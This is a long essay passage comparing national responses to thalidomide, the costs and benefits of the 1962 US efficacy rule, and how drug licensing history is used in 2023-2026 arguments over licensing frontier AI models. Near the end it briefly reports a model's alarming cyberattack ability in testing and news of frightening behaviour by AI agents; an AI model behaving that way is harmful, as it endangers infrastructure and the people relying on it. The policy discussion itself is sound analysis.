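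This probably happened because the reviewers had the same kind of evidence as everyone else. In the late 1950s regulators did not routinely ask for tests in pregnant animals. A license requirement lets officials refuse a drug, but they also need a reason to refuse it. Kelsey and her colleagues had one because Merrell's file was poor, and they were lucky to receive the application later than the Swedes did.

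East Germany is the only country in this comparison whose existing approval system kept the drug off the market. Its central committee of drug experts rejected thalidomide, and no affected births are known there. The country tightened its requirements anyway in June 1964. The new rules, published in the official law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1964), required a company to show a medical need for a new drug and to submit pharmacological and clinical reports. They also made tests for damage to germ cells or embryos part of the standard toxicity work. At the time, West Germany still could not refuse a drug over the results of such tests.

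Sweden and Norway acted faster on a later suspicion, that hormone pregnancy tests such as Duogynon caused malformations. Sweden banned the tests in 1972 and Norway in 1973, while Schering went on selling its product in West Germany until 1981. Whether the tests caused malformations is still disputed. Approval laws cannot fully explain the difference either, because the United States waited until 1975 to act and Britain until 1978.

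### Harm and the timing of licensing

The victim counts in the table are not strictly comparable, since some cover all known births and others only survivors.

| Country | Approximate victims | Rules when thalidomide arrived | First response | Binding premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 5,000 births | Wartime permit rule, void from 1959 | Fuller test reports, 1964 | 1978 |
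| Britain | 500 survivors | None for ordinary drugs | Voluntary committee, 1963–64 | 1971 |
| Sweden | Just over 100 survivors | State approval | National register of malformations, mid-1960s | 1934 |
| Norway | 10 recognized cases | State approval | National register of births, 1967 | 1928 |
| United States | 17 births | Notification, with a 60-day clock | Drug Amendments, 1962 | 1962 |
| East Germany | None known | Approval by an expert committee | Stricter test rules, 1964 | Before thalidomide |

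West Germany is strong evidence that harm is not enough to bring about licensing quickly. It had the most victims, they were easy to identify, and a West German doctor had found the cause, yet licensing still took sixteen years. The disaster probably helped bring it about, but the claim that disasters lead to licensing does not predict very much if it allows for sixteen years, a European directive and a change in export markets.

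Norway and Sweden had drug approval rules before both thalidomide and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. A smaller or forgotten scandal may have prompted those rules, so the two countries do not settle the stronger claim that legislatures adopt licensing only after a disaster or near miss. But they make it hard to argue that a country needs a catastrophe on the scale of thalidomide before it will license drugs. The United States also needed few victims of its own before it acted, but that was because it could see the victims abroad.

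The order in which these countries responded fits their existing institutions and prepared proposals better than it fits their numbers of victims. The United States had an agency with 24 years of experience and a bill already in the Senate. Britain had neither, but it had a national health service and an industry willing to make a voluntary commitment, and it began with a voluntary committee. West Germany's health office had no power to judge drugs, and nobody was eager to rewrite the country's new drug law.

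Six countries are too few to separate these causes, and their responses were not independent, because they were reacting to the same drug and could read about each other's laws. *The environments of reproductive and birth defects research in the U.S. and West Germany* also cautions against treating the American and West German responses as simple opposites, because the two countries' science and drug industries had much in common. A different choice of countries might also change the result. A fuller test would have to include France, Italy and Japan, which all sold or regulated drugs under their own rules.

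## What the efficacy rule removed, delayed and cost, 1966–2026

The efficacy rule took unproven drugs off the market, and this is its easiest benefit to count. Between 1938 and 1962, companies introduced thousands of drugs without having to show that they worked. By 1984 the FDA had ruled on more than 3,000 of these products and found about a third of them ineffective. The rule's costs are harder to measure because they consist mostly of drugs that arrived late or that nobody developed.

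### The Drug Efficacy Study

The FDA had too few reviewers to judge the older drugs. In April 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. The academy's *Organized Collections*, a guide to its archives, puts the number of drugs at 3,000 to 4,000. The National Research Council's *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966* set the review's scope as every drug cleared from 1938 until October 10, 1962, the day Kennedy signed the amendments.

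The National Research Council, the Academy's working arm, set up 30 panels of specialists. Two of them reviewed about 300 heart and circulation drug products, according to the editorial *Cardiovascular Drugs*. The panels separately graded each of the more than 16,000 claims on drug labels, so one product could receive several grades.

| Grade | What it meant | What usually followed |
|---|---|---|
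| Effective | Good evidence supported the claim | The claim stayed |
| Effective, but | The drug worked, with some reservation | The company revised the label |
| Probably effective | The evidence was promising but incomplete | The company had 12 months to supply more |
| Possibly effective | There was little evidence | The company had six months to supply more |
| Ineffective | No acceptable evidence supported the claim | The FDA moved to remove the claim or the drug |
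| Ineffective as a fixed combination | Nothing showed that each ingredient in a mixture added something | The FDA moved to remove the mixture |

The panels applied a more lenient standard than the FDA's later rules on controlled trials. They read published studies, FDA files and company submissions, but members could also draw on their own experience with a drug. The panels still judged both the evidence and the labels to be poor in their final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969).

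Companies went to court to keep their products. Panalba, a mixture of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin, was one of Upjohn's best sellers. The panels found that the mixture worked no better than tetracycline alone, while novobiocin added side effects. Upjohn argued that doctors had used Panalba successfully for years. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not by themselves substantial evidence. The Supreme Court's 1973 decision on Lutrexin then let the FDA deny hearings to companies that had no proper trials.

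The American Public Health Association sued because the FDA was moving too slowly. Drugs that the panels had rejected were still on sale years later. In 1972 a federal judge ordered the agency to finish the review within about four years, but the review took much longer. By 1984 it had covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 of them effective and 1,051 (32 percent of those decided) not effective, and 167 were still pending.

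This figure counts a rarely prescribed product the same as a best seller, so it does not mean that a third of the medicine Americans took was useless. A negative verdict meant that nobody had produced adequate evidence that a drug worked, which is different from proof that it did nothing. A company selling a cheap old drug with no patent might reasonably have decided that a trial wasn't worth the money, and some useful drugs probably disappeared this way.

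The review also made competition easier. Once the FDA had found an older drug effective, another company could sell a copy by filing an abbreviated application, without repeating the trials. Kefauver had lost all his patent provisions in 1962, but the review still helped patients buy cheaper versions of drugs whose patents had expired.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the amendments had done patients more good than harm. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold in the United States before. He then fitted a statistical model to data from before 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs each year, mainly from the recent size of the markets for prescriptions and doctors' services, and he used it to estimate how many would have appeared without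 the law.

The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual average was about 16. *The Real Thalidomide Baby* (Glauberman, 1997) cites this gap of 25 a year from Peltzman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

Peltzman valued the missing drugs by estimating their consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for them and what they would have cost. He also estimated how much the law saved consumers by keeping them from buying new drugs that didn't work. He thought this saving was small, because doctors soon stopped prescribing useless drugs anyway. He concluded that, on balance, the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

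The most serious problem with the first part of this argument is that the decline in new drugs began before the law. New chemical entities fell from more than 60 in 1959 to roughly 40 in 1961 and fewer than 30 in 1962, by a common industry count, and Kennedy did not sign the law until October 1962. Companies may have held back some drugs while they waited to see what Congress would do, but a good part of the fall came before the efficacy rule could have caused it. If researchers were already running out of easy discoveries, a model fitted to years of rapid growth would have predicted too many drugs.

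The missing drugs may also have been less important than the average new drug. The FDA argued in the 1970s that the number of major advances had stayed fairly steady and that the decline was mostly in minor variations on existing drugs. This is plausible, since a company facing an expensive trial would first drop the products with the least to offer. But Peltzman had looked for a shift toward more important drugs and found little sign of one. The two sides classified drugs differently, and the FDA had an obvious interest in its conclusion being accepted.

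David Dranove and David Meltzer's *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?* (1994) found that the average time from a drug's first patent application to its American approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to almost 14 years in the 1980s. The more important drugs moved through development and review considerably faster than the rest, so the average overstates their delay, though they too took longer than they once had.

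Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker than his count of drugs. He assumed that doctors learn from experience which drugs work, and that useless drugs soon stop selling. But Panalba sold well for over a decade. A doctor who prescribes a useless drug will see many apparent successes because of natural recovery and the placebo effect. Spending on a useless drug is also a poor measure of the harm to a patient who takes it instead of an effective one. Kefauver and four other senators warned in a 1962 report, quoted by Glauberman, that "a safe but ineffective drug may well be positively injurious".

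### The drug lag

Peltzman compared the United States with its own past. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared it with Britain, which had no general efficacy rule until 1971. His 1973 study followed 180 new drugs that had gone on sale in one or both countries between 1962 and 1971:

| Where the drug went on sale | Number of drugs |
|---|---|
| Britain only | 77 |
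| United States only | 21 |
| Both, Britain first | 43 |
| Both, United States first | 25 |
| Both in the same year | 14 |

British doctors could therefore prescribe 159 of these drugs and American doctors 103. Wardell called the delay the "drug lag", and the name stuck.

These numbers do not measure how the lag affected patients, because having more drugs available is not necessarily better for them. Wardell tried to assess the effect by looking at what particular drugs could do. His best-known example was practolol, a heart drug that British companies had sold since 1970. He estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. But by the mid-1970s doctors had found that long-term use could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain.

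Practolol supports both sides of the argument. Later trials confirmed that other beta-blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, so Wardell was right that Americans were missing something valuable. But the FDA's slowness also spared them the side effects of practolol, the drug he recommended. A country that approves drugs later can learn from patients elsewhere, as the United States did with thalidomide. Those patients bear the risk, however, and a country can only learn this way if others approve the drugs first.

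### Britain as a comparison

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the same two countries to address the main weakness in Peltzman's study. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), they measured how many new drugs companies produced per inflation-adjusted dollar of research. If scientific opportunities were declining or research was getting more expensive everywhere, productivity should have fallen in Britain too. Any additional fall in the United States could be due to the stricter American rules.

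They found that the research spending needed for each new drug rose about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Dividing six by three gives a rough estimate that the law doubled the research cost of each new drug. The rest of the American increase had causes that the two countries shared.

This is the most convincing of the early cost studies, although Britain was not an ideal comparison. British companies also wanted to sell their drugs in the United States, so they had some reason to run the trials the FDA required, and Britain began its own safety reviews in 1964. Both facts would have made the American law look less costly than it was. But the two countries' industries differed in other ways, and two countries provide only one comparison, so the true effect could be well above or below a doubling. It is hard to believe it was zero.

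In a 1990 study, Thomas found that the FDA's rules sharply reduced research productivity at smaller companies but hurt large companies much less. Large companies also gained sales because they had fewer competitors, much as *Time* had predicted in 1962.

### Why delay gets less blame

A regulator can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by keeping a good drug from people who need it. Both mistakes can kill patients, but the public usually notices only the first.

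More than 700,000 Americans died of heart disease each year around 1970. If Wardell was right about the 10,000 lives, the drug would have reduced that total by a little over 1 percent. Nobody could have identified the people it would have saved, and their families had no reason to suspect the FDA. Thalidomide affected only 17 recorded American births, but the malformations were so rare that doctors could trace nearly every case to the drug.

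Officials respond to this difference. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held hundreds of hearings on drugs the agency was accused of wrongly approving, but rarely if ever held one on its failure to approve a drug. Glauberman argues that thalidomide made caution the agency's basic outlook. Kelsey received a presidential medal for keeping a drug off the market, and a reviewer would be unlikely to receive one for approving a drug six months early.

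The imbalance is real, but critics sometimes exaggerate it. Delay has at least one well-informed opponent, the company that wants to sell the drug. Merrell, for example, telephoned Kelsey constantly. The victims of a bad approval can also be hard to identify, because victims of either mistake are less visible when their illness is common. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Most of those patients will never know whether Vioxx was responsible.

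### AIDS and faster approval

AIDS made the victims of delays in drug approval visible. The patients were mostly young, and they knew they were likely to die within a few years. They also knew which drugs were in trials. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access. They argued that dying people had the right to decide which risks to take.

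The agency had already begun to move. It approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987 on the evidence of one trial with 282 patients. Nineteen people in the placebo group had died, compared with one in the group taking the drug. Over the next few years the FDA and Congress created several faster routes for serious diseases:

- From 1987, expanded "treatment IND" rules let seriously ill patients take a promising drug while trials continued. A later "parallel track" did the same for people with AIDS who could not join a trial.
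- From 1988, the FDA could help companies design early trials for life-threatening diseases and approve a drug without a separate phase 3.
- From 1992, accelerated approval let a company sell a drug that had improved a surrogate endpoint, such as the size of a tumor, if this was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run another trial to confirm it.
- Also from 1992, companies paid user fees when they applied for approval. The FDA spent the money on more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines for its reviews.

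Thalidomide came back through these channels. In the 1960s an Israeli doctor gave it to a leprosy patient as a sedative and found that it relieved a painful complication of the disease. American patients later received it through a compassionate-use program, and the FDA approved it for this complication in 1998, requiring women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception. In 2006 the agency gave thalidomide accelerated approval for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

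User fees had a large effect on the drug lag. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found that about 64 percent of the drugs approved in both the United States and the European Union had reached Americans first. Since the efficacy rule was still in force, this suggests that much of the original lag came from slow, understaffed reviews and not from the requirement to prove efficacy. The comparison does not measure how many drugs companies never developed because the trials cost too much. The FDA approved 53 new drugs in 1996, more than in most years before 1962, but by then the industry was spending far more on research.

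Congress must renew the fee arrangement every five years. The current one expires in September 2027, and Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the renewal terms that the FDA proposed in August 2026. Critics worry that depending on companies for money will make the FDA try too hard to please them.

Accelerated approval has had a more mixed record. The FDA used it in 2011 for Makena, a hormone meant to prevent premature birth. The confirming trial found no benefit, but its results came out only in 2019, and Makena stayed on sale until 2023. For twelve years, pregnant women took a drug without good evidence that it helped them or their babies, which is very close to what the 1962 rule was supposed to prevent. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that confirming trials be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

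### One trial or two

The 1962 law required "investigations", and for decades the FDA took the plural to mean at least two well-controlled trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". By 2026 this exception had become common. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs over the previous five years had won approval on a single study. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 approvals rested more often on one study than on any other number.

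On February 18, 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that requiring one trial for approval would become the agency's "default position". BioSpace's *It's Official* quotes them as calling the two-trial standard a "dogma", though they accepted that it had a strong theoretical basis as protection against false positives. Janet Woodcock, who had run the FDA's drug center for more than 20 years, told the Associated Press that the change made sense. She expected it to matter mainly for common diseases, because the agency already approved many cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial.

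The theoretical argument for two trials starts with the risk of a false positive. In a standard trial, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work. A well-designed trial might have a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works. How far to trust a positive result also depends on how likely the drug was to work before it was tested. The table shows the share of drugs that pass but would be useless under these assumptions.

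| Chance that the drug works, before any main trial | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

A second trial adds little when earlier research already makes success likely, but it adds a lot when success is unlikely. Besides costing money, requiring a second trial means rejecting more effective drugs. If an effective drug has a 90 percent chance of passing each trial, it has an 81 percent chance of passing both, so the stricter rule raises the share of effective drugs rejected from 10 to 19 percent. This calculation assumes the trials are independent, which overstates how much the second one adds, because two trials with the same design can share the same flaw.

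FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document from June, takes a similar approach. It describes two ways to rely on a single trial:

1. The company combines an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence. This would usually come from other controlled trials, for example of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs that the agency has already approved.
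2. If the company has no such evidence, it needs one "highly persuasive" trial, supported by what it learned in the early phases. The trial should measure something that matters to patients, such as death or permanent disability, and show a large and consistent benefit with few missing data. The usual 2.5 percent threshold may be too loose if the drug was unlikely to work.

The FDA may still recommend a second trial if the first left out age groups that would use the drug or included too few people to judge safety reliably. By the rule of three, a trial with half as many people can miss side effects that are twice as common.

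The draft is less sweeping than the February announcement. Prasad had left the agency at the end of April and Makary in May. In its notice of the draft, the FDA points out that the legal standard has not changed and that a company with one trial must always provide confirmatory evidence. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed in practice. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) notes that the document never explicitly makes one trial the default. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the agency could have to justify any request for a second trial.

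The status of the February article is also uncertain. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told Congress that two other journal articles by the pair were not FDA policy, but he did not address the one on trials. The comment period on the draft ended on September 22, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by early October. For now, a company can often plan for one main trial, but it cannot assume that one will be enough and should settle this with the agency before the trial starts.

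### The case for repeal

Charles Hooper, a consultant to drug companies, and the economist David Henderson want to go much further. They want Congress to repeal the efficacy requirement and return to requiring only proof that a drug is safe. They start by arguing that thalidomide was a safety problem, but the rule that followed was about efficacy. They say the rule made drug development much slower and more expensive. In their view, patients and doctors can decide whether a drug is worth trying, and many people have died waiting for officials to decide for them.

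The economist Alexander Tabarrok made a related argument in 2000 about off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a use the FDA has never reviewed. He pointed out that this amounts to a market without an efficacy rule, and that few people want to abolish it. Doctors clearly value the freedom to prescribe this way, since David Radley and colleagues (2006) found that off-label use made up about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs. But 73 percent of that use had little or no scientific support, so it is less clear that doctors use the freedom well.

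Defenders of the rule reply that requiring proof of efficacy also protects patients from unsafe drugs. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. A controlled trial at the University of Chicago showed in 1953 that it did not work, yet doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Nobody knew about the cancer in 1953, so a safety rule would not have helped, but an efficacy rule could have stopped this use of the drug then.

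Early evidence is also a poor guide to what works. In 2017 the FDA described 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had looked promising in phase 2 trials. In phase 3, 14 did not work as hoped, one was unsafe, and seven had both problems. The agency chose these cases to make a point, so they do not show how often promising products fail, but each product might have gone on sale under a weaker rule.

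In July 2021 Hooper and Henderson argued in the Wall Street Journal that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, was a safe and effective treatment for Covid-19. They relied partly on a study that its publisher had just withdrawn over doubts about the data, and they later said they would not have used it had they known. Large randomized trials later found no meaningful benefit. Their mistake does not refute their case for repeal, but most patients would be less able than they were to judge such evidence.

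The defenders' strongest point may be that without the rule, companies would have little reason to run controlled trials. These trials are expensive, and a company that is already selling its drug has little to gain from one that might show it doesn't work. Before 1962, companies often sent the FDA testimonials instead. Repeal would give patients more choices but probably less information about whether the drugs work.

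This reply does not rule out the costs that Peltzman and Grabowski measured, because a rule can prevent a great deal of useless treatment and still keep some valuable drugs from being developed. But deadlines, more reviewers and exceptions for the very sick fixed the long delays of the 1960s and 1970s without repeal. The remaining case against the rule rests on drugs that companies never developed because the trials cost too much, and nobody has found a reliable way to count them.

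## How the case is used in arguments about AI licensing, 2023–2026

Drug licensing became a common model for AI policy in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who testified at the same hearing, wanted an "FDA-like regulatory regime". Two days later, two senators introduced a bill for a new agency to regulate internet platforms. Carpenter (2024) quotes an observer who called the proposed agency "a kind of FDA" for automated content.

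Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Writers have used the history of drug law to argue that governments will wait for an AI disaster, that they should not wait, that licensing would do more harm than good, and that drug rules suit only parts of the AI industry.

### Waiting until people feel the harm

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has said that the head of an AI company told him government would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive, whom Russell did not name, regarded this as the best case. In the worse case, government would stay out and something larger and irreversible would happen. Russell told the story to Gilman in a podcast interview, which Gilman describes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control'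 Transition* also quotes Russell telling it.

Russell's examples of such a disaster were an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks. People would die in the cyberattack because hospitals and medicine deliveries would stop working. He put Chernobyl's toll at about 4,000 deaths and a trillion dollars in today's money.

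Russell wants AI developers to have to show that a system has the necessary safety properties before they release it, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines already do. He does not recommend waiting for a disaster, and in September 2026 he called for this requirement as "a barrier across the track", according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

Some campaigners for AI rules draw the same prediction from thalidomide. They say the scandal produced strong rules because it alarmed the public, and the rules have lasted because patients rarely notice when a medicine that could have helped them arrives late. They conclude that advocates should publicize the AI incidents that best support their proposals.

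The history partly supports this. Kefauver's bill was losing ground until the thalidomide story broke, and the Elixir deaths led Congress to include a premarket check in the 1938 law. But the amount of harm in a country does not reliably predict what its legislature does. The United States adopted licensing after 17 recorded births of affected children, while West Germany, with about 5,000, took sixteen years.

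The public also does not automatically notice a harm. Thalidomide got little attention in the United States until Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story, so the executive's forecast depends partly on how well politicians and campaigners publicize a harm.

Nor does a disaster select the right remedy, as the efficacy rule that followed a safety failure shows.

### Acting before the harm

Chernobyl also appears in the case for acting early. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that regulators set few limits on nuclear technology at first, then made the rules for nuclear power too strict after the accident. In biology, she says, scientists and regulators drew clearer lines as the field advanced. Her institute is a nonprofit that organized a 2023 letter calling for a pause in frontier AI development. She wants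 developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, partly because software is hard to recall.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, compares the United States of its day to the quiet before the Elixir disaster. It takes most of its procedure from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft:

1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation asks the regulator for permission before it starts. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects the model to gain, and its safety and security measures.
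2. While the company trains the model, the regulator monitors the work and lists the requirements for release. The company plans a set of experiments to meet each requirement.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for using it and the safety measures that must continue after release.

The proposal acknowledges that a company might use an unapproved model internally, that reliable experiments might not exist for every requirement, and that the amount of computation might be a poor predictor of which models are dangerous.

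Both works present American drug history as a series of disasters followed by laws, so their main examples show legislators acting late. These examples show the harm delay can do, but they are weak evidence that a legislature will act early if asked. Norway and Sweden, which licensed drugs before either disaster, are better precedents, though Sweden's rule did not keep thalidomide out. An early law protects people only if the required tests can detect the relevant harm. *Certified Safe* seems to reflect this, since its most urgent recommendations include developing better methods for evaluating models and starting early to define when a model is ready for release.

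The two works also simplify Kelsey's role in ways that make licensing look better. Both say she rejected thalidomide, but the FDA never formally refused Merrell's application. It held the drug back under a notification system, so her success is evidence for careful reviewers at least as much as for licensing. *Certified Safe* also credits her with discovering the poison in the Elixir, but the American Medical Association's laboratory identified it. Javorsky says that companies must show a new drug to be at least as good as existing treatments, but the 1962 law did not require this.

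In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan (2026) makes a more recent argument for acting early, which is that society relies heavily on AI developers to discover and reduce the risks of their models. He concludes that making developers pay for harm afterward is inadequate and in some respects perverse. The FDA similarly relied on Merrell for information, and for months it did not know how many American doctors had received thalidomide.

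### Licensing that is too cautious and too hard to undo

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) says that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon appeared to soften his position. Hassett's remark prompted several attacks on the idea of an "FDA for AI".

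The critics rely heavily on the drug lag. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article, gives the example of the beta-blocker propranolol. The FDA approved the drug in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article argues that officials take the blame for harmful drugs but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting. It adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months.

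In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance blames timid regulators for the lack of growth in drug approvals. He notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number of drugs in testing had grown from about 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000.

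The drug lag was real, and officials do get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. But much of the lag had gone by the 2000s, while the efficacy rule was still in force, so licensing does not have to be as slow as it was in 1970. Marchand's figures are weak evidence of excessive caution, because most drugs that enter trials fail, and any increase in testing takes years to reach the approval stage. The 10 to 15 years a drug takes include laboratory research and trials as well as the FDA's review. Still, the critics are right that time matters more for AI. A 180-day review, the limit Congress set in 1962, would take up 40 to 60 percent of the 10 to 15 months before a newer model replaced the one under review.

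Their argument about competition also has historical support. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that the broadcasting licenses he oversaw came to protect the businesses that held them. Drug rules likewise hurt small companies more than large ones.

Some parts of a licensing system are harder to undo than others. Congress has kept the efficacy requirement for 64 years, while the FDA took a quarter of a century to create faster routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. An AI license might change sooner, because companies and customers would notice a delayed model at once. But even if the change took only five years, developers would have replaced several generations of models by then.

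In June 2026 the government used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* makes a different prediction about permanence: the controls would fall away, but they had set a precedent for requiring a license. It also predicts that Anthropic would propose FDA-style licensing as the replacement. The controls were easy to undo, since the government lifted them a couple of weeks later, as Gilman notes. It is too early to know whether they set a lasting precedent.

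The Cato Institute (2026) fears that an AI version of the FDA would punish companies out of political favor. The drug law offers some protection against this, since a rejected company can demand a hearing and appeal to a federal court. Informal control may offer neither a hearing nor an appeal. The United States may already have such control in the form of de facto licensing, as the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

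As an alternative, Out of Control suggests voluntary testing, technical standards and early access to powerful models for people who defend computer networks. Britain's voluntary drug committee shows that such a system can work for several years. But British drug companies depended heavily on the National Health Service, and AI companies have no comparable single customer.

### Rules that fit only parts of AI

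Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as required testing plus a regulator's power to refuse approval. Daniel Carpenter also wrote the history of the FDA that stresses its reputation. He and Ezell argue that drug regulation works because officials can identify the product and the company, see that tests are taking place, and measure most of what might go wrong. They consider frontier AI a poor fit because the product is hard to define, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to its harms, those harms may spread, and many organizations share the work of building and using a model. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* likewise treats AI's harms as unknowns and concludes that a certificate would give "a false sense of security". The FDA's history suggests that some of these problems can shrink. The agency did not define a well-controlled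 trial until 1969, and Carpenter and Ezell themselves say that regulation helped create the conditions it now depends on. They recommend learning from policy experiments and better testing methods before adopting anything as broad as drug licensing.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. A program that reads X-rays, for example, has a stated purpose that regulators can test it against, while for a general-purpose model they would have to identify every possible harm in advance. The 1962 law supports this distinction because it required proof of efficacy for the uses claimed on a drug's label, and a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses to test. The institute also wants regulators to ask what benefits AI systems provide. It finds that the FDA's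 power drops sharply once a product is on the market.

### A warning from other countries

Thalidomide was unusually easy to act on because the harm appeared abroad first, one product caused it, officials could count the victims, and an American reviewer already had the drug's application. The comparisons with AI below are inferences from the history, except those attributed to a named author.

West Germans had been taking thalidomide for four years when Lenz identified the danger, so Americans could learn from the harm in other countries. A company that releases a model online can reach most of the world on the same day, so no country would have much time to see what happened elsewhere. Javorsky points out that ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users within two months.

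Releasing a model everywhere at once also removes one way of finding the cause of a harm. Researchers compared places and periods with and without thalidomide, and the German epidemic ended after Grünenthal withdrew the drug. If every country receives a model in the same week, researchers have no unexposed country for comparison. If a harm took four years to trace, as thalidomide's did, and each generation of models lasted 10 to 15 months, three to five generations would appear before the cause was found.

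Anthropic tightly restricted the release of its Mythos Preview model, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. Early users of a model released this way could provide the kind of warning that foreign patients provided in 1961. But Merrell's distribution of thalidomide was also limited, and it revealed nothing about birth defects because nobody kept proper records. A staged release helps only if someone monitors the early users and has a duty to report what goes wrong.

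Alarming test results could also prompt regulation, as foreign victims did in the thalidomide case. According to Gilman, Fable 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks in testing was alarming enough that the Commerce Department acted three days after its release. Russell told him that the White House was beginning to discuss an FDA-like system with the major AI companies, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier. This looks like a near miss without victims, but a test result is much easier to dispute than a child's injuries and less likely to hold the public's attention for the three months Congress needed in 1962.

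### One drug and one cause

Lenz could trace most of the malformations to a single drug, but an AI harm may involve the company that trained the model, another that built a product with it, and the person who used the product. Anyone seeking damages would have to show which of them caused the harm, which the AI Now Institute considers a significant barrier.

People may also disagree about whether the AI system was to blame. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a pattern in 2026 in which reports of frightening behavior by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were soon followed by "debunkings" that blamed poor programming or bad security. Some people also doubted that thalidomide caused the birth defects, but the end of the epidemic after the drug's withdrawal settled the question.

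That proof might not be available for AI. If a company withdrew a suspect model, many users would switch to a similar one, so the harm could continue even if the first model had caused it. Anyone with a copy of an open model could keep using it, a problem that Wheeler compares to pirate radio.

Withdrawing thalidomide settled the argument about the drug. It also ended most of the harm, because the last exposed babies were born within about eight months. Waiting for a disaster is a much worse plan if nobody can stop the disaster once they recognize it, and Russell's unnamed executive feared a disaster of that kind.

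### Victims who could be counted

Doctors noticed thalidomide's victims because phocomelia was almost unknown before the drug. An increase in a common harm is much harder to notice. Suppose a country records a million cases of online fraud each year, and the total normally rises or falls by 3 percent. If a new model caused 10,000 more cases, the total would rise by 1 percent, too little to detect in the annual figures. That would be almost 600 times the number of American thalidomide births, but a legislature might never learn about the victims.

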